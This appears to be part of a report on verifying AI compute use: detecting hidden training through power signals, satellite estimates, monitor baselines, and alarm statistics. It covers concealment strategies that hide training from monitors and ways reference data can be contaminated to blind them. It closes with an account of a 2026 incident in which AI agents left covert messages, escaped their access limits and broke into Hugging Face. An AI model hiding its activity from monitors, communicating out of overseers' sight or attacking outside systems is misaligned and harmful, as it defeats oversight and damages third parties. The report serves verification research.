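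The tracker may change rows between windows, but loses one point for each row it moves. The best path for training rises from 0.88 to 0.94 to 1.00 Hz. It scores 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7, or 2.3 per window. The best path for inference goes from 0.94 to 1.00 Hz and back. It scores only 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4, or 1.3 per window, because the high scores are scattered and the path loses points moving between them.

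For each cell, the tracker stores only the best total of any path that ends there, so it doesn't have to try every path. For example, a training path can reach 0.94 Hz in the second window from three cells in the first. Coming from 0.88 Hz brings 3 − 1 = 2 points, staying at 0.94 Hz brings 0, and coming from 1.00 Hz brings −1 − 1 = −2. The best total is therefore 2 + 3 = 5, and the tracker can discard the other two routes. Moving on to 1.00 Hz in the third window gives 5 − 1 + 3 = 7. A real five-minute recording has 36 windows and about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but this method needs only about 18,500 comparisons.

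The tracker reports training if the best path's average score exceeds a threshold. Inference can average 1.3 by chance over three windows, but random variation mostly averages out over 36. In the simulations, a threshold of about 0.91 kept the false-alarm rate at 1%.

### Detection rates and the meter they require

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building in which one large job used 90% of the power for AI and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They compared 200 five-minute recordings of the large job training with 200 of it running inference. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. An approximation of the best possible test detected them all, so a better method could gain at most four percentage points.

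The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 200 inference recordings, two of which triggered the tracker. The true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

The meter has to sample fast enough to follow the cycle. The table gives detection rates for different meters when the operator isn't trying to hide the run.

| Readings per second | Period each reading averages over | Detection rate |
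|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Close to 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

A one-second average works poorly because it covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so the high and low phases cancel out. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. A billing meter that records a total every half hour is useless for this purpose. Two readings a second for an entire building still take up very little storage.

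The meter's position also affects detection, because some data centres smooth their power draw to protect the grid, and the equipment that does this can weaken the rhythm before it reaches the meter. When the simulated supply equipment removed at least 90% of the signal near 1 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. A verifier should therefore find out what equipment lies between the meter and the chips, and place the meter on the chips' side of any energy storage.

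### Operators who try to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight concealment strategies at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of them, the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings. Two of the other three settings hid 12% and 24% of recordings but more than doubled training time. The third hid 55% without slowing the GPUs, and a variant of it hid 73%, the highest share of all.

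Those last two strategies make the model learn less from each unit of compute, so the operator needs more of it to reach the same result. A verifier can also watch for much longer than five minutes. The table shows what happened over 200 simulated days of training under each strategy.

| | Costlier strategy | Cheaper strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
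| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute needed | 267% | 93% |

With the same GPUs, a 30-day run would take about 58 days under the faster strategy and 110 under the slower one. These estimates come from training a model with 30 million weights, so they may not hold for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger. Adjusting the training settings reduced the faster strategy's overhead only to 81%.

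The day-long test combines recordings in a running score, much like the test for detecting leaked weights. The verifier needs 5,000 reference recordings made when no large training run was under way. If a fraction p of them score at least as high as the new recording, the test multiplies the running score by 1/(2√p). A recording in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one in the middle by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the running score reaches 1,000. A recording that scores higher than all 5,000 references multiplies the running score by about 35, so two in a row can trigger the alarm within ten minutes. The test raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

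Under the cheaper strategy, monitoring for longer doesn't always help. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test might never have caught them. A more thorough calculation, which combines all possible paths instead of using only the best one, raised the detection rate for single recordings from 28% to 36%.

The verifier also has to decide when to restart the score. Without restarts, the total chance of a false alarm at a site stays near 0.1%, but after one quiet day the score is so low that an obvious training run would take about 90 minutes to trigger the alarm. Restarting every day avoids this delay, but 100 sites would produce about 36 false alarms a year.

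### Other sources of rhythm

Equipment and programs unrelated to training can draw power in a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a power controller that switches on and off, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. They tested three classifiers that used the tracker's score along with other features of the recording. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training. A faster meter would not solve the problem, because two activities with the same power pattern produce the same readings on any meter.

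At least one of these sources exists in real hardware. The A100's power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. Controllers on different GPUs should not be synchronised, so this rhythm is probably less of a problem in a large building. Gravitational-wave researchers discard signals that match known instrument frequencies, and a verifier could do the same using a list of known frequencies for each site. Compiling the list would require access to the site's hardware.

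If the operator is allowed to train small models, the tracker will also detect the rhythm of those training runs. The verifier then needs to know how large a run is, and the hidden-compute bound shows how loose a limit energy readings can put on its size.

All the building-level recordings in the study are simulated. The training part follows a model by Ko and Zhu (2025), who based it on published measurements but could not test it against data from a real facility because companies keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues created the inference part themselves, and nobody has compared it with recordings of real servers. If real inference is more regular than simulated inference, false alarms will be more common. The results are a good reason to test the method on a real building, but the 96% figure is not yet well enough supported to use in a treaty.

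### Estimating capacity from above

An undeclared site has no meter, so the first task is to find the building and estimate how much computing equipment it could hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation does this for its public database. Its analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

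They then count the cooling units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment can draw:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at a Google data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

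Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other available estimates, such as those based on the number of chips. This range may be too optimistic for a new site, because Epoch AI had used some of the same reference data to adjust the model. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't estimate the power use of standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

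Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of computing power. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, so the true figure could be anywhere from 121 to 238 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and it would still be far smaller even with an error of this size. But an inspector couldn't tell from this estimate whether the site complied with a limit of 150 megawatts.

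Converting a power estimate into computing capacity adds more uncertainty, because the result depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's Huawei chips have the computing capacity of 81,000 NVIDIA H100s. At about 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server, the same power could run about 140,000 H100s. Satellites can't identify the chips inside a building, so Epoch AI often has to infer the type from who owns the site and which chips were on sale before it opened.

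Photographs are more reliable for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

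### Checking whether a site is running

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's analysts looked for signs of activity at Horinger: water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and colour fringes on the cooling fans. The fringes appear when the blades are turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as fully operational. In May they saw fringes and cars, and added its 45 megawatts to the total.

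Each satellite image captures only a moment. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger, taken over nearly three years. Images taken months apart could easily miss a training run that lasts several weeks, and a still image can't show a rhythm of one cycle a second.

Thermal images give more direct evidence of activity. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a data centre in Texas taken by the British company SatVu. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the image shows which cooling units and transformers were warm and which were not in use. A warm roof shows that equipment is using power, but an AI data centre of similar size could look much the same as this one, which mines Bitcoin.

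The supply of such images has also been unreliable. SatVu's first satellite failed in orbit about six months into its mission, and Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that its replacement entered service more than two years later, in 2026. Most of the claims about what the images show come from SatVu, which sells the images. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal monitoring of AI sites to future research.

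### Grid connections and electricity statistics

A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. At xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, the local utility reported that one substation had a capacity of 8 megawatts and another 150. Satellite images showed a third about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed this. The three total about 300 megawatts, the site's published capacity, whereas estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500.

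A site can also generate its own power, so inspectors need to count turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside observation can reveal a violation when the rule concerns something visible, such as the number of turbines.

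Regional electricity statistics are a much weaker signal. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) cites official figures showing that data services in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier. The increase is good evidence of rapid growth, but the total doesn't separate AI from other data services or one site from another, and the city had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025. The total is equivalent to an average of about 920 megawatts, so a secret 6-megawatt site would add less than 1%.

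### Chip sales and missing sites

Six megawatts is enough to power 5,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart consider a site of this size too small to find by its power use, and several such sites could train one model together over a network. Sites also become harder to find as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart report that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need only about 2.3 megawatts after two years.

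They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips needed for advanced AI, while hundreds of data centres have enough power to run a cluster of 5,000 such chips. Tracking chips also spares inspectors from visiting the many data centres that do no AI work. But the tracking must continue after a chip's first sale, because smugglers can move the chip to an undeclared site.

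Comparing chip sales with known sites gives a rough estimate of how much computing capacity is unaccounted for. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary smaller sites that nobody has catalogued, since Epoch AI concentrates on large ones. The gap is too wide for the comparison to reveal a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, or even one of 100,000.

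Even for a large, well-documented site, outsiders may not know who uses the chips or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Ulanqab has 221 megawatts of computing power, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The evidence that the site handles training comes from its operator's own description. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips without information about the customers. A customer list would identify who rented the chips, but checking whether those customers trained a model would still require a meter at the site or access to the operator's records.

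## Setting the baseline and testing the fallback monitor

The best time to make the reference recording for a traffic or power monitor is while the action log and job records still work, because they show what was running. If they fail first, nobody can be sure that a recording of "normal" activity contains only permitted work.

The baseline has to cover everything the machine may do. For the job that fine-tunes a model on customer-support tickets, that means loading the data, training, saving the weights and sitting idle afterwards.

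An outside verifier needs the operator's help to set a baseline. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector read the code and measure power draw and network activity while the operator runs its most common permitted workloads. Afterwards, the inspector watches only the measurements, and reads the code again if the measurements depart from the baseline or the workloads change significantly. To protect secrets, the inspector could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this method could be ready in under two years, but they warn that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that they are seeing the true code. Baker and colleagues propose recording permitted workloads on the verifier's own hardware, so that the operator can't interfere, but the recordings must also match the operator's chips.

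### Separate recordings for separate jobs

Fitting the monitor, setting its alarm threshold and testing it each need a separate set of recordings. A model usually gives lower anomaly scores to the recordings it was fitted on than to new ones, so a threshold based on them would be too low and cause false alarms. Testing on the recordings used to set the threshold makes the false-alarm rate look better than it is, as it did for the rule that Gargiulo and Kulp added to their classifier. The three sets should also come from different days, because two windows a few seconds apart in the same run are nearly identical, and testing on one after fitting on the other would show little about how the monitor performs on new recordings.

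With a separate threshold set, the owner can limit the false-alarm rate in advance. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard method. The monitor gives each of n permitted readings a score, with a higher score meaning more unusual. For each new reading it calculates

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least as high)/(n + 1)

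and flags the reading if p is at most α. If the new reading is also permitted and comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false flag is at most α. With 340 readings and α = 5%, the monitor flags a new reading if no more than 16 of the 340 score as high. The smallest possible p is 1/341, or about 0.3%, so 340 readings can't support a limit of one false flag in 1,000. That takes at least 999.

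### The signature check on one GPU

Kimpson tested a monitor of this kind, which he calls a signature check, on the supply current of one NVIDIA H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared work was processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor learned only from these activities, with no examples of training.

| Part | Declared work it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
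| Fit | Answers, prompts and idle time | 57 minutes |
| Threshold set | Answers and idle time | 28 minutes |
| Test day | Answers and idle time, with episodes of hidden training in separate runs | 8.8 hours of declared work |

The monitor divides the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, none of which depends on the overall size of the current. An isolation forest then scores each window. Each of its 500 trees separates the windows used for fitting by splitting them at random values of random features. It takes only a few splits to isolate an unusual window, so that window gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629 because 95% of the windows in the threshold set scored below it.

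The hidden training on the test day ran in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Across 141 of the 188 detected episodes, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The median excludes the other 47 because an alarm was already on when they began. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected only because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes.

The 188 detections without a miss came from seven runs on a single day, so they are weaker evidence than 188 independent detections, which would show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 98.4% (0.984^188 ≈ 0.05). For the shortest episodes, Kimpson claims only a detection rate above 50%. He also didn't test the kind of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected least often.

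The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a busy server, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated answers for only 0.475 hours, during which there were no false alarms. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.475r), which falls to 5% at r = 6.3, so the test can't rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy server. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day, Kimpson would have needed about three days of answer generation without a false alarm.

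The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the threshold to flag from 1% to 10% of the threshold set. But the margin was thin. When Kimpson resampled the two recordings in the threshold set, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, while the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658.

For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to examples of training. It gave 98.8% of the permitted windows in the threshold set a score of exactly zero, so the same rule put its threshold at zero. A single vote for training among its 500 trees was therefore enough to flag a window it had identified as AI work. The classifier also caught every episode, but it raised three false alarms during the 0.475 hours of answer generation.

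The two monitors' alarms also mean different things. An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something outside the declaration. This alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, while the classifier raised no alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm from the signature check to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

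### How a reference recording fails

Leaving a declared activity out of the reference can produce opposite results, depending on where it is missing. The table shows the results when Kimpson changed the two parts of the reference and rescored the same test day.

| Activities in the fit | Activities in the threshold set | Threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, prompts, idle | Answers, idle | 0.629 | All 188 detected | One in 8.35 hours |
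| Answers | Answers | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | On 99.97% of the time |
| Answers | Answers, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None |

With only answer generation in both parts, the monitor failed loudly, because an idle GPU was unlike anything it had learned.

Adding idle time only to the data used to set the threshold stopped those alarms, but it also made the monitor miss hidden training. The forest had still not been trained on idle time, so it gave idle windows very high scores. The threshold rose to 0.786 to let most of those windows pass, and hidden training scored below that.

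This mistake would be easy to make. Someone annoyed by constant idle alarms might add idle recordings to the threshold set, see the alarms stop and consider the problem solved. The higher threshold would also hide other omissions from the fit. Prompt processing was missing too, and the monitor flagged every window of it at the lower threshold but none at the higher one.

The right repair is to add idle recordings to the fit too. An owner can also calculate the threshold separately for each declared activity. If one activity raises the threshold as sharply as idling did here, the fit probably doesn't cover that activity.

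### Positive controls and contaminated references

Testing the monitor on openly run training, the positive control that exposed this silent failure, can fail to reveal that the reference is already contaminated with unauthorised work. When Kimpson included training in the threshold set, the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Yet it still flagged more than 99.6% of openly run training and flagged declared work less often than before, so a verifier who tested it only with openly run training would conclude that it worked.

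The baseline recording needs to be entirely free of training. With a threshold at the 95% level, training in about one window in twenty can be enough to remove the protection. If the data used to fit the monitor includes training, the monitor can also learn to treat it as permitted work and fail to detect it.

Bashari and colleagues explain why this kind of fault tends to go unnoticed. Unusual readings in a threshold set normally have high scores, so they raise the threshold and reduce both false alarms and detections. The researchers recommend checking a limited number of the highest-scoring reference readings by hand, perhaps 50, and removing only those confirmed as outliers. Removing every high-scoring reading without checking would also discard unusual but permitted work, which would push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

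Checking a recording of electrical current by hand means looking up what the GPU was running at the time. This is another reason to collect the reference data while the job records are trustworthy. The method is less suitable against a dishonest operator, because Bashari and colleagues assume that nobody chose the outliers to deceive the monitor. It also examines only the threshold set, so it would not find training runs in the data used for fitting.

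Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recording, under conditions that prevent the operator from training. He likens the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification, a known item that inspectors compare others against. The hard part of that method is showing that the template is authentic.

The controls also need to be more demanding. Each control should resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work it represents would, so a verifier needs to run some disguised training of its own as well as undisguised training. It should keep these examples secret and run them at unpredictable times, as with test events in logs. Replaying an old recording through the software tests the scoring, but running real work on the GPU also tests the probe, the recorder and whether the alarm reaches a person.

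### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that passes these tests can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorised use is rare. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* has a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If a cloud provider applied it once to each of 10,000 GPUs, 10 of which were being misused, it would flag nearly all 10 misused GPUs (0.989 × 10 ≈ 9.9) and about 306 of the other 9,990 (0.0306 × 9,990 ≈ 306), so only about 3% of the flagged GPUs would be misused.

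The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of GPUs that someone is misusing, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are real = b × d/(b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is 0.001, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising d to 100% would leave the share of flags that are real at about 3%. Cutting f to a tenth of its value, 0.306%, would raise the share to 24%. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

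The flags are still useful. A flagged GPU is about 31 times as likely to be misused as one picked at random, and inspecting the 316 flagged machines would probably find all ten cases. An unflagged GPU has only about a 1 in 88,000 chance of misuse. Whether this is good enough depends on how long each inspection takes. Looking up a job record may take a minute, while a visit to a data centre can take days.

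Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed that if most alarms were false, the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate.

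Figures from practice are worse than his example. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a study of one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were designed to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. A power monitor could have the same problem if it correctly identified training that someone had approved but forgotten to declare.

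### Waiting for several flags

The 306 false flags come from a single check of each GPU. If the provider repeated the check every 30 seconds, it would get about 880,000 a day. A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several flags close together. *Merlion* (2021), a paper on a software library for analysing measurements over time, notes that production systems commonly require two high scores within a short period, such as an hour. This can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real without causing the system to miss many more events.

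The table applies Kimpson's three-of-five rule to five windows from each of the 10,000 GPUs. Its last three rows are based on different assumptions about the false flags.

| Rule and assumption | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 306 | 10 | 3% |
| Three of five, all errors independent | 3 | 10 | 79% |
| Three of five, a tenth of false flags from programs that the classifier always flags | 33 | 10 | 23% |
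| Three of five, all false flags from such programs | 306 | 10 | 3% |

If errors are independent, the probability that a permitted GPU triggers an alarm is about 10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694², or 0.027%, so requiring repeated flags prevents almost all false alarms. But if even a tenth of the false flags come from permitted programs that the classifier always misclassifies as training, most of the remaining alarms are false.

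Overlapping windows create another kind of dependence. Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of current, and five of them cover only nine seconds. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector with the same overlap, which looks for new kinds of attack on a language model's safety training. It averages the last ten observations and sounds an alarm after three high averages in a row, but those three averages use only 12 observations in total. The rule still removes many false alarms, because known sources tend to produce isolated high scores and new sources consecutive ones. However, three overlapping high averages are much weaker evidence than high averages from three separate sets of ten observations would be.

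Kimpson's results show how misleading it can be to assume that false flags are independent. An alarm starts when a window is flagged and exactly two of the previous four were too. Those two can be placed in six ways, so if each window has a small, independent probability p of a false flag, a false alarm starts at any given window with a probability of about 6p³. For an idle GPU, p was about 0.001. At 3,600 windows an hour, independent errors would cause a false alarm about once in five years, but Kimpson saw one in 8.35 hours.

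Errors can also cluster around particular events. In five recordings of answer generation, the signature check flagged five of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its recording. A server that often restarts its jobs could therefore have a higher false-alarm rate than one that runs the same job all day.

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, point out the same problem in monitors for machines such as vehicles and power equipment. Simulations had shown that assuming readings are independent gives consistently wrong false-alarm rates, so they set their own detector's threshold empirically. For a GPU monitor, this means running the complete alarm rule over long recordings of permitted work and counting how often an alarm starts.

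Those recordings have to be very long if the monitor will cover many machines. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Even one per GPU per month would mean about 330 a day.

### Exclusions that outlive their purpose

When a permitted program keeps causing false alarms, staff usually add an exclusion that tells the monitor to ignore it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to exclusions in Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Over nine years, contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% were still in force three years after they were added. An exclusion was no less likely to persist when its rule was the only one in the collection that detected a particular method of attack.

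Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it to quieten an alarm that is bothering people. Removing it later requires somebody to find out why it exists and whether anything still depends on it. Exclusions can therefore accumulate until the monitor fails silently.

The study covers written rules, not power monitors, but a list of ignored programs would probably grow the same way. The owner should give each exclusion a reason and an expiry date, and rerun the positive controls after adding it. Each exclusion should also be based on something a cheater can't easily imitate. Excluding an approved job on a named GPU for a fixed period is safer than excluding any job with a certain name.

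### Repeating the work after a change

A reference can become outdated even if nobody deliberately changes the machine. A small reference that Kimpson made from four minutes of answer generation flagged 29% of answer generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. His main reference, which covered several days, flagged only 0.6% on the test day. Idling was less stable, as the threshold let 99.9% of idle windows pass on the test day but only 91% on the next.

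All five of Kimpson's recordings of answer generation were made within a few days of each other, so they provide little evidence about months of use. Scher and Thiergart also say it is unclear how consistent these signatures will be over time. Until someone measures this, the owner should score a short, witnessed recording of permitted work every week or so and check whether the share of flagged windows grows.

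As with replayed answers, the verifier needs a new reference as soon as the GPU, model, software version, number format, power limit or cooling system changes. A monitor from elsewhere also needs to be recalibrated. For example, Kimpson and colleagues calibrated their building-level tracker on simulated inference, so a verifier would have to reset its threshold with recordings from the real building before using it.

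Owners also need to retest the monitor after improving it. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings. The version fitted only to ordinary work missed the hidden training run that most resembled inference and flagged 2.4% of prompt-processing windows as training. The second version, also fitted to disguised training, caught that run but flagged every prompt-processing window. The original classifier might do better, because Kimpson used different equipment and his reconstruction was 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, compared with 97% for the original. Even so, an owner who tested the second version only on hidden training would have missed the false alarms.

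If the monitor updated its reference automatically while unauthorised use grew slowly, each update would include a little more of that use, and the monitor would come to treat it as normal. It is safer to approve each new reference recording separately, keep the old ones and check that the updated monitor still flags every earlier positive control.

If the work changes after the primary telemetry fails, the owner can't make a trustworthy new reference until the logs are working again. Until then, the machine should run only jobs that the existing reference covers.

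## Combining weak signals and deciding when to stop the system

When unauthorised use is rare, most alarms are false, even from a good monitor. A second signal can make an alarm much more convincing, but it adds little if the same innocent event could have caused both.

### How two signals combine

Suppose an owner wants to know whether an agent is mining cryptocurrency, as the ROME agent did. Mining affects both network traffic and power draw. Before any alarm, the owner puts the odds of mining in a given hour at 1 to 1,000.

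The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears when the suspected activity is happening, divided by how often it appears when it isn't. If the traffic monitor sounds in 40% of hours with mining and 2% of hours without, its likelihood ratio is 20. If the power monitor sounds in 30% and 3% of those hours, its ratio is 10. When the signals are independent, the owner can multiply the ratios:

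odds after both alarms = 1/1,000 × 20 × 10 = 1/5

Odds of 1 to 5 correspond to a probability of 1 in 6, or about 17%.

Now suppose that software updates cause many of the false traffic alarms and also raise power draw. In ordinary hours with a traffic alarm, the power monitor might then sound 20% of the time instead of 3%. If it still sounds in 30% of mining hours, a power alarm in addition to the traffic alarm multiplies the odds of mining by only 30/20 = 1.5. The odds are then 30 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%.

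An owner can estimate this overlap from past false alarms. If the power monitor also went off during 10 of the last 50 false traffic alarms, the overlap is 20%. Few owners have enough real mining cases to count, so they have to get the corresponding figure for real mining from positive controls.

The absence of an alert is also evidence. If a third, independent monitor catches 90% of mining and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary hours, the likelihood ratio when it raises no alert is 0.1/0.99, which cuts the odds of mining to about a tenth of their previous value. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitor has failed silently, the odds fall only to about 28% of their previous value. A starting probability of 17% falls to 2% in the first case and 5% in the second.

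The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, which are usually a guess. At 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 1,000, the two independent alarms would give a probability of 67%. Higher starting odds make sense for a job that gives an agent more reason or opportunity to break its limits.

### Why a small probability can justify a pause

The owner should pause the system when the probability of the suspected activity exceeds C/(s × L), where C is the cost of a pause, L is the harm from the activity and s is the share of that harm that a pause would still prevent.

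Suppose a six-hour pause costs $18,000, the harm would be $2 million and a pause would prevent half of it. The probability threshold for pausing is then 18,000/1,000,000, or 1.8%. The traffic alarm alone raises the probability to about 2%, which is just enough. Both estimates for the combined signals, 3% and 17%, are also above the threshold, so the owner can pause the job without first settling whether the signals are independent. If the harm were $400,000, the threshold would be 9%, and the decision would depend on whether they are independent.

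At a 3% probability, about 33 of every 34 pauses would be unnecessary. Together, the 34 pauses would cost $612,000 and prevent $1 million of harm on average, so the policy would still pay for itself. That probability would be a poor reason to accuse a customer or delete an agent's work, but a pause is reversible and gives staff time to find better evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident as a series of signals

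OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In May and June it was training research models on tasks that often gave agents no internet access and no permitted way to communicate. Some agents began leaving notes for one another on the internal server that supplied software packages. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, later used the server for messages too.

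The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | They did not grasp the wider implications | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Alert about a port scan, in which a program tries many connection points on other machines | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and reaching other machines | Let the run continue |
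| 4–5 July | Package server fails, then an alert | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator access to the server | Took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 11–13 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | An attack of unknown origin | Cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to check |
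| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

The response of 5 July dealt with a real break-in, but those in charge did not understand why the message board mattered. The repair blocked the known route and, as a side effect, cleared the board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

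During the intrusion, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. Hugging Face could say only that an autonomous agent system was responsible. According to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model powered the agents.

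The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether its machines appeared in Hugging Face's records, it might have found the link up to three days earlier.

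### What outsiders could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

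Their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle what OpenAI's staff knew or why they made their decisions. OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation from the scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

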